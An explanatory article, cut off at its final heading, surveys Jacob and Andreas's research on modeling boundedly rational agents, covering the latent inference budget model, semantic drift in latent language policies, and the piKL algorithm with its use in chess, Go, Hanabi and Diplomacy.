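# Athul Paul Jacob and Jacob Andreas on modeling boundedly rational agents

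## What are Jacob and Andreas trying to model?

Athul Paul Jacob and Jacob Andreas are computer scientists who worked together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 2019 to 2024, Jacob as a doctoral student and Andreas as his adviser. With colleagues, they wrote five papers about agents that lack the time, knowledge or computing power to pursue their goals perfectly. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a chess player, a person describing a color to a stranger, a program playing a board game, or a language model answering a question. In part of this work, they try to infer from behavior what an agent wants and how far ahead it plans. In the rest, they build agents that play or communicate well while behaving in ways people recognize.

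Mistakes make it hard to infer someone's goal from their actions. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction although the quickest way to the hospital is to the right. An observer who assumes that drivers always choose well must conclude that this driver is going somewhere else. If the driver wants to reach the hospital and has misjudged the route, the observer has mistaken a planning error for a different goal.

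*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) illustrates the problem with a maze that contains colored stars. The agent will walk to a blue star, but it prefers an orange one when both are available. Then the maze changes so that the orange star is harder to find, though the best route to it is no longer than before, and the agent goes to the blue star. No fixed set of preferences makes all three routes optimal. A simpler explanation than a change in preferences is that the agent still prefers orange but cannot look far enough ahead to find it. People allow for such limits from an early age. The paper cites a 1995 study by the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff as evidence that 18-month-old children can infer a goal from an attempt that fails completely.

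### From perfect choice to noisy choice

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is the number an agent tries to maximize, and it encodes the agent's goal. In the maze, the orange star carries a larger reward than the blue one. The observer sees only the actions and has to infer the reward from them. Bounded rationality means pursuing a goal with limited time, knowledge or computation, so that the agent's choices fall short of the best.

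The usual way to put bounded rationality into a formula is the Boltzmann model, which Jacob and colleagues trace to a 1959 book by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(β · R(s, a))

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, R(s, a) is the reward for doing so, and β sets how noisy the choice is. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each action's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two actions have rewards 1 and 0, then at β = 1 the exponentials are 2.72 and 1, and the better action has probability 2.72/3.72, or 0.73. At β = 5 the exponentials are 148.4 and 1, and the probability rises to 0.99. At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to choose either action, and as β grows without limit the probability of choosing the better one approaches 1.

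An observer can also use the formula to judge how much to infer from a single choice that may be a mistake. Suppose the observer thinks an agent is equally likely to want A (reward 1 for A, 0 for B) or B (the reverse), and then sees it choose B. If β is 1, the odds that the agent wants B are 2.7 to 1, so a slip remains quite plausible. If β is 5, the odds are 148 to 1. One observation would settle the question if the agent always chose perfectly, which is what the observer at the junction wrongly assumed.

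Researchers have applied the model to whole routes, stated preferences and corrections as well as single actions. However, the probability it assigns to an action depends only on how good the action is, and not on how much work it takes to discover that. In the star maze, the rewards and the lengths of the best routes are the same before and after the change, so the formula gives the same probabilities in both cases. Some later versions let β vary with the situation, but as long as β is not negative, the better action is always at least as likely as the worse one. Lowering β can make the agent choose between the stars at random, but it can't make the agent reliably settle for the blue one. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas proposed an alternative, the latent inference budget model (L-IBM), which estimates how many steps of search an agent performs before it acts.

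### Distance, equilibrium and signals

The other papers need three more ideas, one from information theory and two from game theory.

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution, p, is from another, q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

It is zero when p and q are the same, and large when actions that are common under p are very rare under q. If p is the Boltzmann chooser above and q is a coin toss between two actions, it is 0.11 when β is 1 and 0.65 when β is 5. Swapping p and q can change the value, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

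The Boltzmann model's policy is the most random one that still earns a given average reward, where "most random" means closest in KL divergence to a policy that picks every action equally often. Jacob and Andreas's algorithm piKL finds strategies that earn a high reward while staying close to how people play. Its basic idea is to replace the equal-probability policy with one that imitates human play.

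A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep right or both keep left. Many games have several equilibria like this, and the rules of the game do not determine which one the locals use. A newcomer who keeps left where the locals keep right can cause a crash, even though keeping left is part of an equilibrium.

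In a signaling game, one player knows something and sends a message, and the other must interpret it and act. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) gives a small example. An instructor sees either a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, and an executor then pushes a red or a blue button. Both earn a reward if the button matches the shape, whatever the message was. Two codes therefore work perfectly, each the reverse of the other. If the messages are the English phrases "push red" and "push blue", only one code uses them with their English meanings, but both codes earn the same reward.

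### Five papers

Jacob and Andreas's first joint paper, written with Mike Lewis of Facebook AI Research, starts from that small game. It studies latent language policies, in which an instructor program writes commands in ordinary language and an executor program turns them into detailed actions. When the two learn together purely from success at a task, they can start using words in ways that no longer match the words' meanings, a failure called semantic drift.

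Jacob and colleagues worked out when this happens in the button game. Each player starts with some probability of using the English code, and if the two probabilities sum to less than 1, training ends in the reversed code. For example, if the executor starts at 60% and the instructor at 30%, the executor will end up pushing blue whenever it receives "push red", and the pair will earn full reward. Training one executor with two instructors at once, on tasks that pair the shapes and buttons in opposite ways, prevents this. If the instructors start out alike, their initial errors pull the executor in opposite directions and cancel, so an executor that starts above 50% stays above it. The proof covers only players with a single adjustable number each.

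For a harder test, the researchers used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and attack an opponent's base. They paired executors with an instructor that had learned only by imitating people, so an executor that had drifted from the usual meanings of words would misunderstand its orders. An executor trained on three versions of the game won 60.7% of matches in this pairing, against 48.4% for one trained on a single version. The gap was partly due to practice, because the first executor had played three times as many games. When the single-version executor was also given triple the training, the lead shrank to 1.5 percentage points, and to between 2.4 and 4.2 points in three other pairings with unfamiliar instructors. Training on varied tasks did preserve the meanings of words, but by less than the first comparison suggests.

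The piKL paper, *Modeling Strong and Human-like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, followed in 2021–22. Andreas, in a curriculum vitae from 2025, marks Jacob, David Wu and Gabriele Farina as its equal first authors; the others are Adam Lerer, Hengyuan Hu, Anton Bakhtin, Andreas and Noam Brown. Three papers then came out close together in late 2023:

- *The Consensus Game*, with Yikang Shen and Farina, sets up a signaling game between two ways of questioning the same language model.
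- *Regularized Conventions*, with Farina alone, applies the mathematics of piKL to how people say one thing and mean something more specific.
- The L-IBM paper, with Abhishek Gupta of the University of Washington, estimates how long agents think.

Jacob connects most of this work in his two theses. *Learning Effective and Human-like Policies for Strategic, Multi-Agent Games* (Jacob 2022), his master's thesis under Brown and Andreas, starts from a dilemma. Programs that imitate people predict human actions well but may be weaker than experts. Learning by trial and error, or searching through possible moves, produces strong programs, but people may find their actions hard to understand or coordinate with. Jacob presents the 2021 paper as an answer to this dilemma for communication and piKL as an answer for decisions.

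Jacob's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Building Strategic AI Agents for Human-centric Multi-agent Systems*, extends this work. It again begins with piKL and latent language policies as models of human-like behavior. It then turns to agents built on piKL for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and negotiation, and finally applies piKL to language with Regularized Conventions and the Consensus Game. The abstract does not mention the L-IBM. That fits the thesis's subject, building agents that can deal with people, since the L-IBM is mainly a tool for analyzing existing agents. The L-IBM work does draw on piKL, however. For their chess experiments, Jacob and colleagues cite the piKL paper as evidence that a search algorithm is a good model of strong human players, and they also take their point of comparison from it.

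### What they say they want, and what they tested

The collaboration seems to have ended with Jacob's doctorate. ML Anthology's list of Andreas's publications, *Andreas, Jacob*, runs into 2026 and has no paper with Jacob after 2024. The list omits the main language-processing conferences, where two of their five joint papers appeared, so it doesn't quite rule out a later one. Andreas has since worked on related questions with other people. *Learning How Hard to Think* (2025) is about how much computation a language model should spend on each input, and *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2026) is about building rational agents that explore and act like people.

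According to *Athul Jacob*, a biography on the website of the investment firm General Catalyst, Jacob is now co-founder and chief AI officer of Percepta, a General Catalyst company that applies AI in what he calls critical industries. HLTH (2025) reported at Percepta's launch that he would lead its research lab with the computer scientist Costis Daskalakis. In March 2026, he published a post in Percepta's *Field Notes* about systems that learn and improve through deployment.

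Andreas is still at MIT, and Zewe (2026) describes him as newly tenured in *Learning the language of machine learning*. He also leads the MIT side of AI research at a joint laboratory with IBM (MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab, *Jacob Andreas*). According to Zewe, he is now interested in training models to describe themselves accurately, so that researchers depend less on external tools to find out what happens inside them.

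Most of the public statements about the joint work come from Jacob. In *Reasoning and reliability in AI*, an article from MIT's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, he said he was interested in understanding how people behave, through multi-agent systems and language, and in using what he learns to build better AI. The article presents the Consensus Game as a way to make language models more truthful and reliable. In MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior*, Jacob described an assistant that has observed a person's past behavior, recognizes that they are about to make a mistake and offers a better option. Alternatively, it might adapt to the person's weaknesses. Neither Jacob nor Andreas takes a position on catastrophic risks from AI in either article.

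Jacob, Gupta and Andreas did not test such an assistant in their experiments. They fitted the L-IBM to recorded maze routes, descriptions of colors from a game between pairs of people, and moves from human chess games. They checked how well it predicted choices and whether the planning limits it inferred made sense. The maze routes came from five simulated agents whose planning depth the researchers had set, although MIT News writes of inferring "someone's navigation goals". The closest the researchers come to discussing help is a remark that, in the star maze, an observer who knew how far the agent could search might hint at the start that it should move right.

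## Can an observer infer how much an agent thinks before it acts?

The agent's choices in the star maze make sense to an observer who knows how far ahead it can search. The L-IBM adds this search limit, which the Boltzmann model lacks, and estimates it from the agent's behavior.

### How the model works

The length of the search is the agent's inference budget. The L-IBM assumes that every choice comes about in the same way:

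1. The agent draws a budget at random from its own distribution. A strong chess player's distribution might favor long searches, and a beginner's short ones.
2. The agent runs a search algorithm for that number of steps.
3. It chooses an action using whatever the search has found so far.

The observer sees the action but not the budget. To find the probability of an action, the model therefore averages over all the budgets the agent might have drawn:

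π(a | s) = Σ_b p(b | η) · π(a | s; R, b)

Here p(b | η) is the probability of drawing budget b, and η stands for the numbers that shape this distribution. The last term is the probability that a search of b steps, aimed at reward R, ends in action a. To fit the model, we find the η and R that make all the recorded actions most probable. Jacob and colleagues give each agent, or each group of similar agents, its own η, and assume that all the agents share one reward, such as winning at chess.

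Calculating this sum could take a lot of computation. If the observer ran a separate search for every budget from 1 to 100, assessing a single action would take 5,050 steps. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms. In their definition, each step of such an algorithm builds on the previous one in a constant amount of time and produces a result that is enough to choose an action. One run of 100 steps then shows what the agent would have done with each of the 100 budgets.

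An invented example shows how the L-IBM's predictions differ from a Boltzmann model's. Suppose that in hard chess positions a shallow search finds the best move 20% of the time and a deep search finds it 90% of the time. A player who finds it 62% of the time must be searching deeply in 60% of cases, since 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%. In easy positions, both searches succeed 90% of the time, so the L-IBM predicts that the player will too.

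A Boltzmann model can also match the 62%. If the rewards of two moves differ by 1, setting β = 0.49 gives this figure. But the model then also predicts 62% in the easy positions if the rewards there differ by the same amount.

The fitted L-IBM can also estimate from a single move whether the player searched deeply. When this player finds the best move in a hard position, the probability that the search was deep rises from 60% to 87%. When the player misses it, the probability falls to 16%. Moves in easy positions provide no information about the budget, because the deep and shallow searches do equally well there.

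### Simulated agents in mazes

Jacob and colleagues first tested the model on five agents they had programmed to move through mazes. Each maze had five exits with different rewards. Each agent looked a fixed number of moves ahead (1, 2, 5, 10 or 20), estimated the value of the positions it could reach, and favored the direction that led to the best of them. The estimate gave more weight to nearby exits but ignored the walls, so an agent that looked only a few moves ahead could easily head into a dead end.

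The L-IBM estimated both the rewards and the budgets from the agents' routes. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of moves in new situations. The Boltzmann model predicted 20%, and its noise parameter was about the same for all five agents, although one looked 20 times as far ahead as another.

This test favors the L-IBM because it used the same search and the same kind of estimate that generated the routes. The other scores are also oddly low. A random guess among four directions would be right 25% of the time, so the Boltzmann model did worse than chance, and Jacob and colleagues do not explain why. They also do not report how accurately the L-IBM recovered the rewards, although the purpose of the exercise was to infer goals. Because the agents chose their moves partly at random, the L-IBM would make some errors even with perfect estimates of the rewards, but Jacob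 and colleagues suggest that all its remaining errors come from wrong estimates.

### People describing colors

The second experiment used Colors in Context, a dataset of games between pairs of people that Will Monroe and colleagues published in 2017. Both players see three colors. The speaker knows which one is the target and describes it, and the listener tries to pick it out. The data cover 46,994 rounds in 948 games.

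Speakers often adapt their words to the other colors on the screen. For example, they may call a bluish purple "blue" if a purer purple is next to it. Rational Speech Acts (RSA) models this as a speaker and listener repeatedly reasoning about each other. It starts with a literal listener, who considers only the ordinary meanings of the words. A speaker then chooses words in proportion to how likely they are to lead that listener to the target. The next listener works out which target such a speaker probably had in mind, and the process can continue.

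Suppose a listener must choose between a bluish purple and a pure purple. A literal listener who hears "purple" is equally likely to choose either, and one who hears "blue" chooses the bluish one 90% of the time. A speaker who reasons about this listener will call the bluish color "blue" 64% of the time and the pure one "purple" 83% of the time. A listener who reasons about that speaker and hears "purple" will choose the pure color 70% of the time, up from the literal listener's 50%. In the L-IBM, the budget is the number of rounds of this reasoning.

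Jacob and colleagues fitted a separate budget distribution to each of three difficulty levels, set by how similar the colors were, and then to each of six skill levels, set by how often a pair won. As one would expect, the fitted model included speakers who reasoned about the listener only in the hardest rounds, and it treated the weakest pairs as entirely literal and the stronger ones as a mixture of literal and reasoning speakers. The noise parameter of a standard RSA model showed no such clear pattern.

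The budgets did little to improve predictions, though. With pairs grouped by skill, the L-IBM identified the target from the speaker's words 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the model with a noise parameter. With rounds grouped by difficulty, its accuracy was 82.7%, below the 83.3% of the literal listener, which does not reason about the speaker. The test set held about 4,700 rounds, so each figure has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and most of these differences could be due to chance. Jacob and colleagues state in their abstract that the L-IBM matches or outperforms Boltzmann models, but the color results fit "matches" better.

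### Chess players and their clocks

According to MIT News, the researchers took inspiration from chess players, having noticed from earlier studies that players think less before simple moves and that strong players spend longer than weak ones planning in difficult games.

To model this planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible moves from the current position. At each step, the program follows a path down the tree to a new position, estimates its value, and uses that estimate to update every move along the path. On the way down it chooses the move with the highest score:

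score(a) = Q(a) + c · π₀(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Q(a) is the average value found so far for move a, and π₀(a) is the probability that a person would play it, as estimated by a network trained to imitate people. N is the number of visits to all the moves in the position, and n(a) is the number of visits to a. The exploration parameter c sets how strongly π₀ influences the search.

Suppose the search has made 16 visits. It has visited move A, which people play 60% of the time, 7 times and values it at 0.1. It has visited move B, which people play 10% of the time, 3 times and values it at 0.2. With c = 1, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.3, so the search explores A next. With c = 0.25, the scores are 0.175 and 0.225, so it explores B.

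The piKL paper had already modeled differences between players by adjusting c, whereas the L-IBM adjusts how many steps the search runs. Jacob and colleagues compared the two approaches on games from the website Lichess. They trained the imitation network and the value estimates on about 6 million moves, then fitted the budgets to another 50,000 and tested the predictions on 12,040 more. The table shows the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly in each of the three experiments. "Rival" means the Boltzmann or noise parameter in the mazes and colors, and c in chess.

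| Task and grouping | No search | Fixed search | Rival | L-IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, by agent | 5 | 16 | 20 | 44 |
| Colors (target), by skill | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Colors (target), by difficulty | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Colors (listener's pick), by skill | 80.4 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 83.1 |
| Colors (listener's pick), by difficulty | 80.4 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| Chess, by player's rating | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.77 | 44.17 |
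| Chess, by opponent's rating | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.84 | 44.17 |
| Chess, by time control | 42.06 | 43.64 | 43.61 | 44.15 |

About three-quarters of the L-IBM's gain over pure imitation in chess comes from using search at all, since a fixed search of 100 steps reaches 43.64%. With players grouped by rating, the L-IBM leads the model with the rival parameter by 0.40 points. This is about one standard error, since each score on the 12,040 moves has a standard error of about 0.45 points. Comparing the two models move by move would be more precise, because both faced the same positions, but Jacob and colleagues do not report that comparison. The L-IBM also leads in the other two groupings, but these reuse the same data, so they are not independent confirmation.

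The inferred budgets rise with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed, from games of under half a minute to games of 25 minutes or more. The effect of time is the most convincing, because the clock limits how long a player can think. The effect of skill is harder to interpret. The model gives all players the same habits and the same judgment of positions, so if strong players recognize good moves at a glance, it can account for their better play only by assigning them longer searches. The budgets also describe groups of players, because they were inferred from 50,000 moves pooled across many people, although MIT News reported that the method needs just a few traces of an agent's past actions.

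A later chess program, Allie, uses direct evidence of how long people think. Jacob is the second author of the paper about it, *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang et al., 2024), and Andreas was not involved. Zhang and colleagues trained Allie on 91 million fast games to predict people's moves, their thinking times and the games' results. Its predicted thinking times have a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. When Allie predicts a longer thinking time, it runs a proportionally longer search.

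To test this, Zhang and colleagues had several versions of Allie and an older program play 7,483 games against 2,412 people. They measured the gap between each program's playing strength and its opponents' in Elo, the standard chess rating. The average gap was 49 points when search length varied with the predicted thinking time, 80 when every search had the same length, and 127 with no search. Against opponents rated about 2500, the version with varying search played at 2528 and the one with fixed search at 2318.

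However, both versions of the search matched people's moves 55.9% of the time, and Allie without search matched them 55.7% of the time. Spending computation where people spend time made Allie a better-matched opponent but did not make its individual moves more human. Search did improve the predictions for players rated 2300 and above, which fits the idea that experts rely more on search.

### Separating goals from limitations

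In the chess and color experiments, the researchers already knew people's goals, which were to win the chess game and to get the listener to pick the target color. They trained the chess model's value estimates before fitting the budgets, and in the color game they learned word meanings and budgets together. Only the simulated mazes required the L-IBM to infer an agent's goals and limits together, the problem that the star maze illustrates.

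Without further assumptions, an observer can't infer both what an agent wants and how well it plans from its behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward plus a planner, a rule that turns any reward into behavior. They prove that any reward can account for any behavior if the planner is free to vary. The agent that walks to the blue star may prefer orange but search too briefly. It may also be a perfect planner whose reward is to do whatever it did, or a perfectly bad planner that always does what its reward ranks lowest.

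More observations don't help, because all these explanations predict the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, because the absurd pairs are among the simplest, and reversing both the reward and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the sensible one. An assistant that picked the wrong pair could work directly against the person it was meant to help. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about people that can't be learned from behavior alone.

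Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to keep these assumptions to a minimum. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, and that either the person is close to optimal or the observer knows the reward in some of the tasks. A neural network then learned from examples how the person plans. This sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned inaccurately, which hurt the results far more than the learning helped them. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle ground between learning everything from data and building in what is known about human biases.

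The L-IBM takes that middle approach by fixing the search algorithm and inferring from the data how long it runs. Because the search always looks for higher reward, the model rules out a planner that always acts against its own preferences. The same search also has to explain behavior in both easy and hard mazes, so an agent that takes the orange star only when it is easy to find will look like one with a short search.

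These conclusions depend on the choice of algorithm. Jacob and colleagues criticize earlier models for making strong assumptions about how people plan, and their own framework accepts any anytime algorithm. But whoever applies it must still pick one and decide how the agent judges positions where the search stops. If an agent avoids the orange star because it has forgotten where the star is, an observer using an L-IBM built for the maze may still infer a short search.

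Other researchers at MIT have worked on the same problem. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) criticized earlier models of goal inference for treating people as mostly optimal. Tan Zhi-Xuan, who co-wrote it, has also worked on a system that infers a person's goals while they are still acting, by assuming that people plan a little at a time. According to Zhi-Xuan's *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming*, the system can handle hundreds of possible goals in real time and tolerates mistakes caused by limited planning.

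### Forgetting, harder tests and better help

Forgetting can produce behavior that looks like poor planning. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, cite the L-IBM as an account of limited inference and build a similar model of limited memory. Their simulated agent sees an object in one room and must then walk to the matching object elsewhere. If it forgets quickly, it goes back to check, and if it forgets immediately, it guesses without looking.

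Their method recovered the rate of forgetting from fewer than 100 steps, with an average error of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Partway through one run, it could not distinguish a rate of 0.4 from one of 0.6 because both led to similar actions. The method also required advance knowledge of how the environment worked and what form the forgetting took.

How much an observer can learn also depends on the task. Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, simulated agents that planned one, two or three steps ahead. The agents paid to uncover rewards in a branching tree and then chose a path through it. In a tree two levels deep, the observer identified how many steps ahead an agent planned a third of the time, no better than chance. This happened for the same reason that an observer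 can't infer the budget from easy chess positions. In a tree six levels deep, accuracy rose to 72%.

Deeper trees also helped the observer tell limited planning from limited memory. When both varied, there were six possible combinations, and the observer picked the right one 88% of the time in a tree five levels deep but again did no better than chance in the shallowest tree. No single tree was best for every purpose. The observer also knew exactly how the agents planned, which nobody knows about people.

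An assistant that could infer such limits might use them to decide what help to offer. In the 2025 experiments on forgetting, a simulated assistant learned to leave agents with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful ones of what they had seen, and tell the most forgetful ones what to do. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, consider a different limit, the effort it takes to judge a suggestion. A programmer may reject a good code rewrite because it is too large to check. In their model, the probability of acceptance rises with the value of the change and falls with its distance from the current version.

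An assistant that models a user's limit can learn from a refusal. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the suggestion that reveals most about the limit is one the user will probably reject. In simulations where suggestions were hard to judge, an assistant that planned around the user's possible responses reached the user's goal 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for one that modeled the same limit but considered only the next suggestion. When suggestions were easier to judge, the extra planning did not help.

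## How can a model be skilled and still behave like a person?

In the L-IBM, imperfect choices result from a search that stops too soon. Jacob and Andreas's earlier algorithm, piKL, is instead based on the idea that skilled people mostly do what others usually do in the same situation, but choose another action when it is clearly better.

The algorithm responds to the dilemma in Jacob's master's thesis. Programs that imitate people tend to be too weak, while stronger ones tend to behave unlike people. The strongest version of Maia, a chess program that imitates people, learned from about 10 million games between players rated 1900 to 1999. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, judge that it is weaker than the average player in that group except in the fastest games. Maia does not plan ahead, and people have little time to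 do so in those games.

Programs that learn by playing against themselves can become highly skilled, but they play less like people. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of the Go program KataGo, ranging from strong amateur to superhuman level. These versions predicted between 35% and 43% of human moves, while a network that imitated professionals predicted 57.8%. In a competitive game, this difference mainly makes a program hard to learn from, but it matters more when people have to cooperate with the program. For example, a self-driving car at a four-way stop needs to follow the drivers' existing convention rather than one it worked out by itself.

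### Reward minus a penalty

An agent that uses piKL tries to maximize

U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected reward of policy π, and τ is the anchor policy, usually a network that imitates people. The regularization strength λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to stay close to the anchor.

For a single choice with known rewards, we can find the best policy directly. Written out, the objective is the sum over all actions of π(a) · [u(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a))]. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the expression in square brackets must have the same value for every action. Rearranging gives

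π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ)

If the anchor makes all actions equally likely, this is the Boltzmann model with β = 1/λ. Otherwise, the agent also favors habitual actions. Suppose that 80% of the time people choose an action worth 0, and 20% of the time they choose one worth 1. The agent will choose the better action 23% of the time at λ = 5, 40% at λ = 1 and 97% at λ = 0.2. An action that people choose less often needs a larger advantage in value. At λ = 1, an action that people choose 1% of the time must be worth 4.6 more than its only alternative for the agent to choose both equally often.

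### Chess and Go

In chess and Go, MCTS already does something similar, so Jacob and colleagues did not need a new algorithm. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill, Altché and colleagues, 2020) showed that the share of visits each move receives approximates the solution to a penalized problem like the one above. The prior policy is the anchor, and c controls how strongly the solution is pulled toward it. The penalty is KL(τ ‖ π), which has the two policies in the opposite order from the one above, but Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form mattered less than having some reasonable penalty.

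They added a 50-step search to three versions of Maia and to their own Go network. The table shows how often each program predicted the human move, and how often the version with search beat the version without it.

| Percentage | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess moves predicted, players rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
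| Chess moves predicted, players rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess moves predicted, players rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go moves predicted, professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Chess games won, Maia1900 | – | 72.2 | 79.5 | 88.0 | 92.2 | 94.4 |
| Go games won | – | 73.2 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 94.6 | 96.4 |

At c = 2, search raised the accuracy of Maia1900, the version for players rated 1900 to 1999, from 53.2% to 54.3%, and the Go network's from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard errors are about 0.1 points or less. Both programs won about 88% of their games at this setting. With the weaker anchor of c = 0.5, they became stronger still but predicted people less well than imitation did.

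Search helped most with strong players who had time to think. For players rated 1900 to 1999, it added 0.8 points of accuracy in three-minute games and 2.2 points in 15-minute games with 15 extra seconds per move. The second figure has a standard error of about 0.6. Jacob and colleagues did not test these programs against people, so the win rates show that the programs improve on imitation, but not that they are as strong as the players they model.

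### When everyone chooses at once

Ordinary MCTS does not work in games where players move at the same time, because the value of an action depends on what the other players are about to do, and their choices depend on what they expect others to do. Jacob and colleagues built piKL-hedge for such games by adding an anchor to Hedge, an algorithm that learns from repeated imaginary rounds of play.

Hedge works by keeping regret low. A player's regret is the reward it would have earned by using the best single policy in every round, minus what it actually earned. If always keeping left would have earned a driver 8 points over ten rounds and the driver earned 6, the regret is 2. In piKL-hedge, both amounts include the penalty for leaving the anchor. Each round has three steps:

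1. Each player calculates a policy from its anchor and the average reward Q(a) that each action would have earned so far.
2. Each player draws an action from its policy.
3. Each player sees what the others did, works out what every one of its own actions would have earned, and updates the averages.

The formula in the first step is

π_t(a) ∝ exp( [Q(a) + λ log τ(a)] / [λ + 1/(ηt)] )

where t is the number of the round and η is a learning rate. The term 1/(ηt) makes early choices more random, so that a player doesn't overreact to a few rounds. With a fixed η it shrinks toward zero, and the formula becomes the one for a single choice, τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ). The final policy is the average over all rounds.

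The anchor can also determine which of several equilibria the players reach. Suppose two drivers each earn 1 if they keep to the same side of a narrow road, and the local habit is to keep right 80% of the time. With a strong penalty (λ = 1), the only equilibrium is for both to keep right 90% of the time. With a weak penalty (λ = 0.2), they could keep right almost always, but keeping left 96% of the time is also an equilibrium. The weak penalty only makes players who start from local habits less likely to end up keeping left.

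Jacob and colleagues proved that, with a small enough learning rate, total regret grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds, whatever the other players do. Regret per round therefore shrinks to zero. They also proved that the KL divergence between the final policy and the anchor is at most D/λ in the long run, where D is the range of possible rewards. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium of the penalized game. Judged by the original rewards, neither player could then gain more than λ · log(1/τ_min) by changing alone, where τ_min is the anchor's probability for its rarest action. (With two players, the larger of their two values applies.)

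These guarantees can be loose. If rewards run from 0 to 1, λ is 0.1 and the rarest action has a probability of 1%, a player might still gain 0.46, almost half the range. The limit on the KL divergence would be 10, but the divergence can't exceed 4.6 with such an anchor. In games with more players or shared interests, low regret guarantees only a weaker equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy while the others played as before. The case for piKL in those games therefore depends on experiments.

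### Diplomacy and Hanabi

The main experiment used no-press Diplomacy, the version without conversation. Seven players compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them at the same time. On each turn, the program considered up to 30 likely actions per player, estimated the value of their combinations with a network that had learned from human games, and ran piKL-hedge. Jacob and colleagues tested its predictions on 226 human games. To test its strength, they ran 700 games per setting against six copies of the imitation network, where an equal share of the points would be 14.3%.

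At λ = 0.1, the program predicted people's orders about as well as the imitation network and scored 21.1%. At λ = 0.001, it scored 52.7%, compared with 46.5% for Hedge without an anchor, and its predictions were about 6% more accurate than those of the searches without anchors. Two earlier programs that learned through self-play predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of orders. No setting clearly beat imitation at prediction, and the one that matched it scored less than half as much as the strongest, so combining skill with human-like play was harder here than in chess.

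The choice of opponents may also have helped piKL. All six played from the network that piKL used as its anchor, so it started with a very good prediction of their play. In games among a random mix of eight programs, piKL averaged 32.9% at λ = 0.001, while the best search without an anchor averaged 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so this lead could be due to chance.

Results from Hanabi, a cooperative card game, help explain how staying near human habits can improve play. When two programs played together, imitation alone scored 8.8 out of 25, search with no penalty for departing from the imitation network scored 20.2, and search with a weak penalty (λ = 0.5) scored 23.1. Each program's search chose moves as if its partner would play like the imitation network, and without the penalty both partners departed from that play more often.

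Two later Diplomacy programs use piKL, the algorithm from Jacob and Andreas's joint paper, although Andreas was not an author of the paper on either program. One is Diplodocus, described in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022). It replaces the single λ with a range of values to represent players with stronger and weaker habits, and uses piKL during self-play as well as in games. Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people and earned the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games.

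Cicero also negotiates in English. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) had it predict each player's actions from the conversation so far and use those predictions as anchors. If an ally promises support, the anchor makes support more likely, and piKL then lowers that probability if breaking the promise would benefit the ally. In 40 online games, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents.

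### Staying close to what words usually mean

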